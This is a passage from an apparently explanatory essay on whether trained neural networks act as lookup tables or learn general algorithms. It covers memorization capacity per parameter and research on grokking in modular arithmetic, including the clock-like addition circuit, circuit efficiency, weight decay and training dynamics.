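Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2^(−100), and the trained model gives it 2^(−60). The sentence then takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model alone and 60 with both models, so the trained model has memorized 40 bits of it. If the training data contain the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer, the answer takes almost no bits to encode with a reference model that can do arithmetic. Reproducing the answer then counts as generalization, even if the trained model stored it.

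Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training transformers on random sequences of tokens, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. The models had about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Each model memorized more as the datasets grew, until it reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences.

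Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added precision went unused. These figures are lower bounds on what the networks could hold, because they might store more with a better training method.

They then repeated the experiment with text from the web, which does have patterns. Unintended memorization first rose with the size of the dataset, as it had for random sequences. Once the dataset contained more information than the model could hold, it fell. Predictions of new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved rapidly beyond it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to share information between texts, and that this leads it to generalize. (They call the change grokking, but it comes from using a larger dataset, not from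 training one network for longer.)

The size of the fall depends partly on the reference model, which was trained on a larger collection that included the same texts. A fact that both models have stored does not count as unintended memorization. A second test avoids this problem. Given the first 32 tokens of a training text, models trained on very small datasets could always continue it word for word. Models trained on the largest datasets did so hardly more often for training texts than for unseen texts, so nearly all of their successes came from generalization.

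A model with 20 million parameters still memorized some texts when trained on more text than it could hold. The most memorized texts were those with the rarest words, often in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage given only its first token. This fits Feldman's picture of a learner that relies on general rules and stores unusual cases individually.

### Facts take more room than random strings

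Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a language model can store about 2 bits of usable knowledge per parameter. They invented people with random names and six random attributes, such as birth date, university and employer, and wrote short biographies of them in varied wording. Each person's attributes contain 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. Ten million people, including their names, require about 516 million bits, and a model needs about 290 million parameters to learn them almost perfectly.

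The two estimates differ because Morris and colleagues count every token of a random string, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models must also learn the language around the facts and connect each fact to the right person. After further training, these models could answer questions such as when a given person was born, so they had stored more than the wording of a biography.

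The number of exposures also differs between the studies. Allen-Zhu and Li's models saw each fact 1,000 times, and with only 100 exposures capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. At the settings Morris and colleagues describe, a model would see each sequence in a dataset of 35,700 about 57,000 times. Junk text also reduces capacity. When it made up seven eighths of the training text, capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20, though marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

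Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the 2-bit figure from errors in predicting the facts. They used quantization, which means rounding a model's parameters to fewer bits, as a further test. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits lost almost nothing, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues incorrectly describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate from quantization.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 2 to 4 bits per parameter as a working range for language models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels. Evidently, no single capacity applies to every network, task and training method.

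### A table of the examples or a table of the task

These estimates can be used to check which lookup tables could fit in a network. A table of the training set needs one entry per training example, while a table of the whole task needs one per possible input. The difference is small for arithmetic modulo 113, where half of all questions can serve as the training set, but enormous for photographs and language.

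| Task and network | Estimated capacity | Table of the training set | Table of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division modulo 113, transformer with 200,000 parameters | 158,000 bits | 43,000 bits | 87,000 bits |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron with 1.2 million parameters | 1.2 million bits | 166,000 bits | an entry for each of 10^7,398 possible images |
| Language, transformer with 8 billion parameters | 29 billion bits | about 60 trillion bits | over 10^200 entries for passages of 140 words |

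The last row uses a model that Morris and colleagues mention, which was released in 2024 and trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store one bit for every 520 tokens. If a token carries about four bits, or roughly one per character, the training text contains about 2,000 times more information than the model can hold. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 2,000 for a complete table to fit.

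So this model cannot be a table of all its training data. It could still contain very large tables, since 29 billion bits is more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks.

The two smaller networks could easily store a table of their training sets, so other evidence is needed to show whether training produced one. With only a table of the CIFAR-10 training set, guessing would get about 10 percent of new photographs right. The small Inception network got 86 percent right, even though the same architecture had memorized random labels. Song and Ye found that some small transformers with more than enough capacity to store their training examples learned to divide new pairs of numbers as soon as they had fitted the training pairs.

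## Grokking: a network that replaces a memorized table with an algorithm

Other small transformers fit their training examples perfectly but learn to answer new questions only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues reported and named this delay in *Grokking* (2022). They trained networks of roughly 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Division modulo 97, for example, has 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible questions, since one can't divide by zero. The network trained on half of them and was tested on the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. It could learn about a symbol only from the entries that contained it.

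Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all its training questions correctly. On the other half of the questions, which it had not trained on, it still did little better than guessing after 100,000 steps, and it took almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Its loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers most, rose on those questions until about step 100,000 and then fell. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 100,000 would have concluded that the network was a lookup table of its training set.

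The delay grows as the training set shrinks. One task, combining permutations of five objects, has a table of 14,400 entries. When the training set held 25 to 30 percent of them, removing one more percentage point made the network take 40 to 50 percent longer to generalize. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most other training methods. With the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalized in the 100,000 steps allowed, even with 95 percent of the table. Power and colleagues conclude that those networks had just memorized their examples.

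### How the trained network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out what a network does after the delay by taking apart one that had learned addition modulo 113. It treats addition as rotation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) pictures the idea with a clock that has only seven numbers, 0 to 6, so each is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, past the one before. To add 5 and 4 on this clock:

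1. Look up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. The angle A of the number 5 is 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The angle B of the number 4 is 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43.
2. Combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97
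3. Give each possible answer, with angle C, a score of
   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The highest score goes to 2, which is 5 + 4 modulo 7. No step subtracts 7, because a full turn leaves the cosine and sine unchanged.

On a clock with 113 numbers, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network deals with this by adding up the scores from several clocks, each with its own *frequency*. At frequency k, each number is k/113 of a turn past the one before. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, because it is almost exactly one full turn away, but it scores −0.99 at frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores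 above 0.96 at frequencies 14 and 35, but −0.65 at frequency 52. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5, compared with 1.4 for the answer off by 8 and 2.6 for the answer off by 16.

Several checks support this description. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 mostly follow a single one of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any of the five from the network's output, its performance got much worse. Deleting everything except the five reduced its loss by 70 percent, so the rest was slightly harmful. They also trained four more networks from different random starting points, and each used the same method with its own three or four frequencies. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) found the same kind of solution in a simpler network, for which a formula gives suitable weights directly.

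The algorithm still contains lookup tables. The network stores a list of values for each of the 113 symbols, and its first step is to look up the lists for the symbols it is given. These lists are its only source of information about where a symbol belongs on the clock. The tables have one row per number, whereas a table of sums has one per pair. The network therefore resembles Levesque's pamphlet, which combines a small table of single-digit sums with a procedure for using it.

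### Three phases behind one jump

The network's accuracy on new pairs jumped at around epoch 10,000, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five final frequencies, they could measure how much saved copies of the network from earlier in training relied on them. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after the five frequencies are removed from the network's output. Removing them should make little difference if the network has memorized the pairs. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the algorithm works on its own.

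| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the loss on the training pairs stays flat and near zero, so the usual measures don't reveal any change. But the excluded loss rises, which shows that the network increasingly depends on the algorithm for answers it had already memorized. The sum of its squared weights falls during this phase, and falls faster during cleanup.

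The algorithm is therefore largely in place thousands of epochs before the network answers new pairs correctly. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other operations, attributes the delay to noise from the memorized solution. Both mechanisms raise the score of the right answer on training pairs, but on new pairs the memorized solution raises the scores of wrong answers. The algorithm's answer scores highest only once the memorized solution has shrunk enough.

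All five networks finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The two measures can't predict those times because calculating the measures requires knowing the final frequencies. It also requires knowing the algorithm, which took a great deal of work to identify even for this one small task.

### Why weight decay favours the algorithm

The Occam bound guarantees that a short program that fits the training pairs will also do well on new ones, but it doesn't explain why training would replace a memorized solution with such a program. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation based on weight norm.

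A network that answers every training question correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, that is, by raising the right answer's score further above the others. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training therefore favours whichever *circuit*, or internal mechanism, produces the most confidence for a given weight norm. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit *efficient*.

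A memorized solution needs more weights, or larger ones, for each example it stores. The algorithm needs neither, because it already gives the right answer for additional examples. Suppose that, for a given level of confidence, memorizing takes one unit of squared weight norm per 100 examples, and the algorithm takes 12 units regardless of the number of examples.

| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the algorithm |
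|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 12 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 12 |
| 3,831 | 38 | 12 |

The *critical dataset size* is the number of examples at which memorizing and the algorithm have equal weight-decay penalties, here 1,200. The numbers are invented, but the real critical size for addition modulo 113 seems to be of this order. Below the critical size, memorizing has the smaller penalty. Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it doesn't change the critical size.

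Training can also combine the two circuits. Suppose that doubling a circuit's contribution doubles its weight norm and so quadruples the penalty on its weights. The total penalty is then lowest when each circuit's share is inversely proportional to the penalty it would incur alone. With 3,831 examples, the algorithm supplies 76 percent of the confidence on training pairs and the memorized solution 24 percent, for a total penalty of 9.1 units instead of 12 for the algorithm alone. On a new pair, the algorithm adds more to the right answer than the memorized solution adds to a wrong one, so the network is correct. With 400 examples, the shares are 25 and 75 percent, and the network is usually wrong. Accuracy can therefore change abruptly near the critical size even though the shares change smoothly. If a circuit's output grows fast enough with its weight norm, the total penalty is lowest when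 the network uses only one circuit.

The delay occurs only if the algorithm is slower to learn than the memorized table as well as more efficient, because a network that learned both equally fast would favour the more efficient circuit from the start. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths training could adjust. Grokking appeared when the generalizing circuit was more efficient but slower to learn than the memorizing one. There was no delay when both were learned equally fast, and when the generalizing circuit was less efficient, it never replaced the memorizing one.

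Both circuits in the simulation were lookup tables. One had the right answer for every question, and the other had confident wrong answers for all the questions outside the training set. The complete table won because the researchers had assigned it a lower weight norm. So the argument doesn't depend on how a circuit works, and a complete table would also win in a real network if the network could store it with a low enough weight norm and training could find it. But in a real network each additional entry requires more weight norm, and training doesn't supply the entries for questions outside the training set.

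### Making a network return to memorizing

Varma and colleagues checked how the weight norm each mechanism needs changes with dataset size by measuring the two mechanisms separately. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorized. They trained others on large datasets to get networks that used almost only the algorithm, and checked that more than 95 percent of the output followed the trigonometric pattern. For a given level of confidence, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, while the others needed about the same norm at every dataset size. Networks trained from different random starting points varied a great deal, perhaps because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others.

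If efficiency decides which solution a network uses, the switch from a memorized table to an algorithm should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they answered every one correctly, then continued training on only a small part of the same data. The networks still answered nearly every pair correctly if this subset was above a certain size, but below that size they got almost every pair outside it wrong, an effect the researchers call *ungrokking*.

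The researchers had only removed examples, so this differed from the forgetting that often happens when a neural network learns a new skill. The algorithm still gave the right answer for every remaining example, so the loss on those examples cannot explain why the network stopped using it. The change happened at the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The researchers found similar reversals in nine other tasks, and in most of them the strength of weight decay also made no difference.

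Nanda and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. Their networks for addition modulo 53, trained on about 840 pairs, never generalized with the usual weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. They suggest that there was less to memorize, so it took a stronger penalty to favour the algorithm. By the argument above, a stronger penalty can't change which solution has the lower penalty, but it can speed up the switch from memorization to the algorithm. The runs with the usual setting may have been too short.

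Near the critical size, a network may end up with a mixture of the memorized table and the algorithm, and so with partial accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly finished this way, including one that reached 83 percent accuracy on new pairs. Others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, possibly because training kept finding more efficient versions of the algorithm.

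These experiments also show that no single critical dataset size applies to every run. One network trained from scratch reached about 70 percent accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the algorithm kept about that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The solution a network ends up with therefore depends on its starting weights as well as on how efficient each solution is.

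Nobody has reverse-engineered the memorized solution as Nanda and colleagues did the algorithm. Varma and colleagues write that they do not understand how it works, and they measure its strength as what remains of the output after subtracting the trigonometric part. They found at least two forms of it, one of which gives the same answer to a + b and b + a. A network that memorizes in that way gets a new pair right if the training set contained the same pair in reverse order. The memorized solution behaves much like a table, but that doesn't show that it stores rows and searches them.

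The theory is also incomplete, because networks can grok without weight decay, as the division network did. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reviews rival explanations and finds no unified one. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) shows how the outcome varies with the strength of weight decay.

### Proofs that the weights go on shrinking

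Two proofs from 2025 describe what weight decay does after a network has fitted its data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this using a model with two weights. The model predicts the sum of x₁ and x₂ as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this example exactly, so the solutions form a line.

The weights start at (−1, 1), and training quickly moves them to the nearest point on the line, (0, 2). The model then answers the training question correctly, but it computes 3 + 5 as 0 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 10. From there, weight decay slowly moves the weights along the line to the point with the smallest norm, (1, 1). The norm falls from 2 to 1.41, and the model now adds any two numbers correctly. With weaker weight decay, the weights stay closer to the line but take longer to reach (1, 1).

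Musat proves that larger networks behave the same way when the weight decay and the training steps are very small. Close to the set of perfect solutions, the loss pushes the weights almost straight towards that set and hardly at all along it. Weight decay therefore determines how the weights move along the set, and they follow the path that reduces their norm fastest. In small networks trained on modular addition, the weights followed this path most closely just as the networks began to generalize.

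Musat also simulated this slow phase for addition modulo 37. The simulation changed only the values that represent each number, and recalculated the other weights at every step so that the training answers were always exactly right. Accuracy on new pairs stayed at chance for 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000. By then the numbers lay on circles, as they do in the network for addition modulo 113. A network can therefore arrive at the circles without making any training errors.

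*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a similar result for a broad class of training losses. With weight decay of strength λ, the network first trains almost as if there were no weight decay and settles on a solution. After a time of about 1/λ, it begins to drift among solutions with the same training loss towards those with a smaller norm, so halving λ roughly doubles the time before the drift begins.

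In one of their experiments, a model had to reconstruct a 20 × 20 grid of numbers from half its entries. They had built the grid from only three patterns. The model soon matched the visible entries exactly, but it used many more than three patterns and got the hidden entries wrong. As its weights shrank, the extra patterns disappeared and it recovered the original grid.

Neither proof shows that the smaller solution is the right one, and Boursier and colleagues point out that theirs does not by itself imply better performance on new cases. In the two-weight model, the example 1 + 1 = 2 also fits the rule "double the second number", whose weights are (0, 2). If that were the real task, the model would be right as soon as it fitted its example, and weight decay would then make it wrong. Norm reduction turns memorization into generalization only when the true rule has a smaller norm than the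 other ways of fitting the data.

The proofs also don't cover the kind of loss used in the modular addition experiments by Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues. A network that fits its data can always lower that loss slightly by making its predictions more confident, so without weight decay the weights never converge. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) builds on both proofs and extends the analysis to common training methods, including the one used in these experiments.

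*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests this by training networks on modular addition with different learning rules. Under some rules, the networks fitted the training pairs but still got almost every new pair wrong after 15,000 epochs. These networks kept more weight in directions that didn't affect their training answers, which is the weight that decay should remove. In all nine configurations tested, the amount of this leftover weight was enough to tell the networks that failed from those that succeeded.

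### What the algorithm is an algorithm for

Even after a network reaches perfect training accuracy by memorizing, further training can evidently replace the memorized solution with an algorithm that works for every case. Training can also reverse the replacement when too few examples remain for the algorithm to be more efficient than memorization. A trained network is therefore less likely to remain a table, at least when the task has a rule that the network can represent efficiently and the training set is large enough.

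Modular arithmetic suits this change unusually well. Varma and colleagues note that it offers one efficient solution that generalizes and one inefficient solution that memorizes, with nothing in between. They expect larger networks to combine many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how fast they develop. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but this required a somewhat unusual training setup, and the effect was weaker than in arithmetic.

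The network also isn't an agent, since it takes no actions and has no goal. Its inputs can be treated as a position on a ring of 113 squares and a number of squares to move. The sum is then the next position, so the network computes the ring's transition function. That makes it a world model by Richens and colleagues' definition, which a complete table of the sums would also meet. The network is not an explicit model, though, because nothing in the system uses its predictions to choose a move.

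## What decides whether training leaves the memorized solution

If training stops at the memorized solution, the network is in effect a lookup table of the training set. On modular arithmetic, some networks leave that solution within a few hundred steps, some take almost a million, and some never leave it. Researchers have varied the data, network size, weight decay and optimizer to find out why.

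### Data and width

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, set up 384 training runs on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The runs covered every combination of three network widths and four values each of the training share, the learning rate and the weight decay. The networks were perceptrons with two hidden layers and 100,000 to 960,000 parameters. Training broke down in 28 runs. Of the other 356, 297 reached 95 percent accuracy on new pairs within 150,000 steps. For those 297, Kataria fitted the formula

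T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where T is the number of steps before the network generalizes, H is its width, D is the share of the full table used for training, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay.

Doubling the training data therefore cuts the time by a factor of about 4.1, while doubling the width cuts it by a factor of only 1.2. A wider network also needs more computation per step, so by Kataria's estimate doubling the width more than triples the total computation needed to reach generalization. Doubling the weight decay cuts the time by a factor of 1.6, and less when data are plentiful. The strong effect of data fits the circuit-efficiency account, in which extra examples make only memorization less efficient.

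The formula accounts for 73 percent of the variation in the logarithm of T, or 82 percent if the settings can interact. When Kataria predicted the results for one value of a setting from the results for its other values, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. Kataria ran each configuration only once, tested only three widths, and left the 59 runs that never generalized out of the fit. The training sets covered 30 to 97 percent of all possible questions, so the exponent for data may be quite different where a training set covers a tiny fraction of the possible cases, as with photographs or language.

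### Networks that generalize without memorizing first

Song and Ye's small transformers often generalized at once even though they had room to memorize. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. For each network size, they measured a memorizing time, the number of epochs needed to fit random answers containing as much information as the real training set. They also measured a generalizing time, the number of epochs needed to answer 99 percent of new division questions correctly.

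The memorizing time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the answers would fill, with capacity measured at 0.785 bits per parameter. On the fitted curve, it rises from about 37 epochs when the answers fill a tenth of the capacity to about 3,100 when they fill half. Small networks therefore memorize slowly and learn the algorithm first. As networks grow, the memorizing time falls faster than the generalizing time, until memorizing happens first and the familiar delay before generalization appears.

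Song and Ye tested this on ten moduli between 97 and 139. For each modulus, they compared the predicted size, where the two times were equal, with the smallest size at which all ten runs showed a delay. The two sizes put the moduli in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But the predicted sizes were typically 48 percent too large, and the error changed with the training settings, so anyone using the method on a new task would have to recalibrate it. The generalizing time is also an imperfect measurement, because a network may do some memorizing while it learns to generalize.

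A larger modulus means a larger training set, which takes longer to memorize. Song and Ye extrapolated their curves and predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no size of network would consistently memorize first. They found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. With enough data, a network of any size they tried could skip the stage at which it resembles a lookup table.

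### How much weight decay it takes

In Kataria's runs, nearly all networks generalized with a weight decay of 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60 percent did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below about 1.0 the memorized solution is stable no matter how long training lasts. But five repeats of one division run in the same paper are evidence against this, since the networks generalized after about 13,000 steps on average with a weight decay of 0.1.

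Verma found a much lower boundary in transformers with 820,000 parameters, trained on half the addition table modulo 97. Across 210 runs, the chance of generalizing passed one half at a weight decay of about 0.016. Nearly every run generalized at weight decays from 0.1 to 2.0, and the time needed fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as weight decay rose. At 10, the network's attention heads, which pass information between positions in the input, all became identical and the network failed. The boundary varied by design, from 0.014 for Mamba, a network without attention, to 0.051 for a perceptron.

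The best weight decay depends even more on the optimizer. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20 percent of the table for addition modulo 97. A perceptron trained by ordinary gradient descent with momentum memorized but never generalized at a weight decay of 0.00001. It generalized fastest at 0.001 and could not fit the training pairs at 0.002. A transformer trained with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, generalized fastest at 5.0, which is 5,000 times the perceptron's best value.

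Most of that difference comes from how the optimizers apply weight decay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) for gradient descent with momentum β, learning rate η and weak weight decay λ. By this measure, weight decay shrinks the perceptron's weights by about 0.03 percent per step at its best setting. AdamW applies weight decay separately from momentum, so the transformer's weights shrink by 0.5 percent per step, 17 times as fast.

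The design of the network seems to matter less. At their best settings, Manir and Rupa's transformers took 1.9 times as long to generalize as their perceptrons, but the five transformer runs varied so widely that the ratio is very uncertain. Three earlier transformer runs with the same weight decay generalized slightly faster than the perceptrons. They also report that perceptrons with four hidden layers never generalized, which they attribute to depth. But wider networks with four layers generalized in all five runs when the weight decay was a quarter as strong and the learning rate was higher.

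### Does the weight norm have to fall?

Weight decay is supposed to work by reducing the weight norm. In 14 runs that Kataria tracked, the norm at generalization was typically 42 percent of what it had been when the network finished memorizing. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of the same width but with different designs and settings all generalized at a similar norm. But the falling norm might accompany generalization without causing it, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link as unclear.

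Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the role of the weight norm by controlling it directly. They trained perceptrons normally on addition modulo 59 and recorded the norm at which the networks generalized. Then, in new runs, they waited until a network had memorized its training pairs and rescaled all its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

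| Norm, relative to the usual value | Median steps before generalizing |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every norm in the table, so they did not need to reach a particular one. The rescaling also cancels the uniform shrinking that weight decay causes, so these networks left the memorized solution while their norm stayed constant. A higher norm slowed generalization, with each extra tenth roughly doubling the time it took. Changing the norm once and then letting it vary freely had little effect. The norm also had much less influence in a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network so that the size of most weights doesn't affect its output.

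The last row shows that an apparent threshold can depend on the length of the run. In a run limited to 20,000 steps, a high norm would appear to prevent generalization altogether, and Truong and colleagues had concluded this from their own earlier, shorter runs. Some of the weight-decay thresholds may likewise mark the point where the switch takes longer than the experiment.

The switch away from the memorized solution is also not always permanent. Verma continued 20 runs for 20,000 epochs, and in four of them the model lost its ability to answer new questions. In one long run, accuracy on new pairs fell to 46 percent.

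### Leaving the memorized solution without weight decay

Once a network answers every training question correctly, it changes further only if something still pushes on its weights. Weight decay provides one push, and whatever remains of the training loss provides another. The usual loss for an example is

−log( e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_k) ),

where z_k is the network's score for answer k, z_y is its score for the right answer, and the sum runs over all answers. In exact arithmetic this never reaches zero, so training should continue even without weight decay.

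Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, show that rounding errors can stop training from leaving the memorized solution. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 2^(−23) to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the right answer's score leads every other by more than about 16, the computed loss is therefore exactly zero, and the example no longer pushes the right answer's score up. Without weight decay, some networks learning addition modulo 113 began to generalize, then stopped improving when this happened to a large share of their examples. Calculating the loss in 64-bit arithmetic let them get further. With smaller training sets, the rounding errors set in before the networks made any progress on new pairs.

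Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponentials in the loss with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Trained on 40 percent of the pairs without weight decay, networks that had stayed at chance generalized after a delay, while their weight norms grew substantially. This is the clearest evidence that a network can leave the memorized solution without weight decay or a falling weight norm.

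A second experiment examined the delay before networks generalize. After a network has fitted its examples, most of each update scales up its existing weights, which raises its confidence without changing any answer. When Prieto and colleagues removed that part of the update, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without a memorizing phase. This would explain why weight decay helps, since it counteracts the scaling. The form of the input also matters. Giving each number a random code of 14 binary digits, instead of its own separate input, made the pairs harder to memorize, and the networks then generalized without a delay or weight decay.

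Growing weight norms are compatible with the idea that training favours efficient circuits, because efficiency is relative to the norm. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Lyu and Li that, in a broad class of networks, gradient descent without weight decay keeps increasing confidence relative to the norm even after the network fits the training data perfectly. Training may therefore favour efficient solutions without weight decay, unless rounding errors stop it first.

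Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and claim to have disproved the need for a lower norm, but their experiment is less direct. They trained a "teacher" network on addition modulo 113 until it generalized. A "student" then learned addition modulo 107, partly by imitating the probabilities the teacher gave each answer. Students generalized without weight decay while their norms rose, even with 20 percent of the pairs. Networks trained on 30 percent of the pairs without a teacher or weight decay had not generalized after 15,000 steps, although Singh and colleagues used the same modified loss as Prieto and colleagues. The students had help from a network that had already found the algorithm, so their success is weak evidence of how a network finds it alone.

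### From fixed features to learned ones

In another account, *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues propose that a network first fits its training examples while hardly changing its *features*, the internal quantities it calculates from the input. In this phase, called the lazy regime, the network in effect finds a weighted combination of features that were random to begin with. It finds a solution that works for new cases only after it starts changing the features themselves, in what is called the rich regime.

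Kumar and colleagues expect a delay when the network's initial features suit the task poorly, the network starts in the lazy regime, and the training set is large enough for the network to generalize eventually but small enough to fit without generalizing. *Position* (2025) reports that several ways of moving a network out of the lazy regime, such as starting with smaller weights or scaling down its output, also remove the delay.

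Weight decay can still be important on this account. Boursier and colleagues say it can trigger or speed up the move to the rich regime, which tends to come much later and less sharply without it. Prieto and colleagues give one reason networks so often need weight decay: rounding errors may otherwise stop training while the network is still in the lazy regime.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that generalization can be delayed without weight decay, using a model simple enough to solve. Each example has a yes/no label, one weak feature that always reveals the label, and d noise features. In a training set of n examples, the noise correlates with the labels by chance. The model quickly learns to use these correlations, which don't help on new examples, and learns the weak feature much more slowly.

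The outcome then depends on whether the noise features alone can fit the labels exactly. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, they cannot. The model soon gets nearly all the training labels right, but the remaining error slowly increases its reliance on the useful feature. Accuracy on new cases eventually reaches 100 percent without weight decay, after a delay inversely proportional to the strength of the useful feature. When there are more noise features than examples, the noise can fit every label exactly. Almost no error then remains to increase the model's reliance on the useful feature, and accuracy on new cases stays at chance.

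Too much weight decay is harmful in this model. It penalizes the weights on the useful feature, which must be large because the feature is weak. With a feature strength of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 was enough to keep the model from ever reaching 95 percent accuracy.

Weight decay can therefore move a network away from its memorized solution, and in many standard setups nothing else does so before training ends. But other factors can have the same effect, and weight decay works only within limits that depend on the network, the optimizer and the task.

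### When memorizing is impossible, disfavoured or stable

A network cannot memorize the whole training set when the answers contain more information than it can store. At Song and Ye's measured capacity, storing the training answers for division modulo 113 would take about 55,000 parameters. They found that slightly smaller networks could answer nearly all the training questions and nearly all the new ones. If the capacity estimate is right, those networks must have used something more compact than a table. By the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, large language models are also too small to store all their training text.

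Training can disfavour memorization even when a network has enough room for a lookup table. Some of Song and Ye's small transformers generalized before they could memorize, while most of Kataria's networks memorized first and later switched to a general solution. Training under those conditions reliably produces something other than a table.

The memorized solution can be stable for several reasons. If the labels are random, there is no rule to find. If there is a rule but too few examples, weight decay still favors memorizing. Singh and colleagues' networks did not generalize from 20 percent of the pairs without a teacher within 30,000 steps. Training can also stall because the network fits its examples exactly and has no weight decay, or because rounding errors have reduced the remaining loss to zero. Under any of these conditions, ordinary training could leave an agent with something much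 like a lookup table. An experimenter who sees no switch can't be sure that the solution is stable, since it may only be slow to change.

Almost all of this evidence comes from small networks learning tasks in which one exact rule gives every answer. Few natural tasks are like that. When no rule covers the rare cases, as in Feldman's analysis, some memorization may be worth keeping. The training settings that work for small networks also may not work for larger ones. With a weight decay of 1.0, Verma's smallest transformer reliably learned modular addition, but one with 85 million parameters collapsed within 3,000 epochs.

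## Tables, heuristics and models inside large trained networks

Nanda and colleagues examined the internals of a small network and showed that it had replaced its memorized answers with an algorithm. Researchers have since examined the internals of much larger networks, and have tested others on cases unlike their training data. Some of these networks contain accurate models of their environment, while others use a method that is neither a lookup table nor a general algorithm.

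### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

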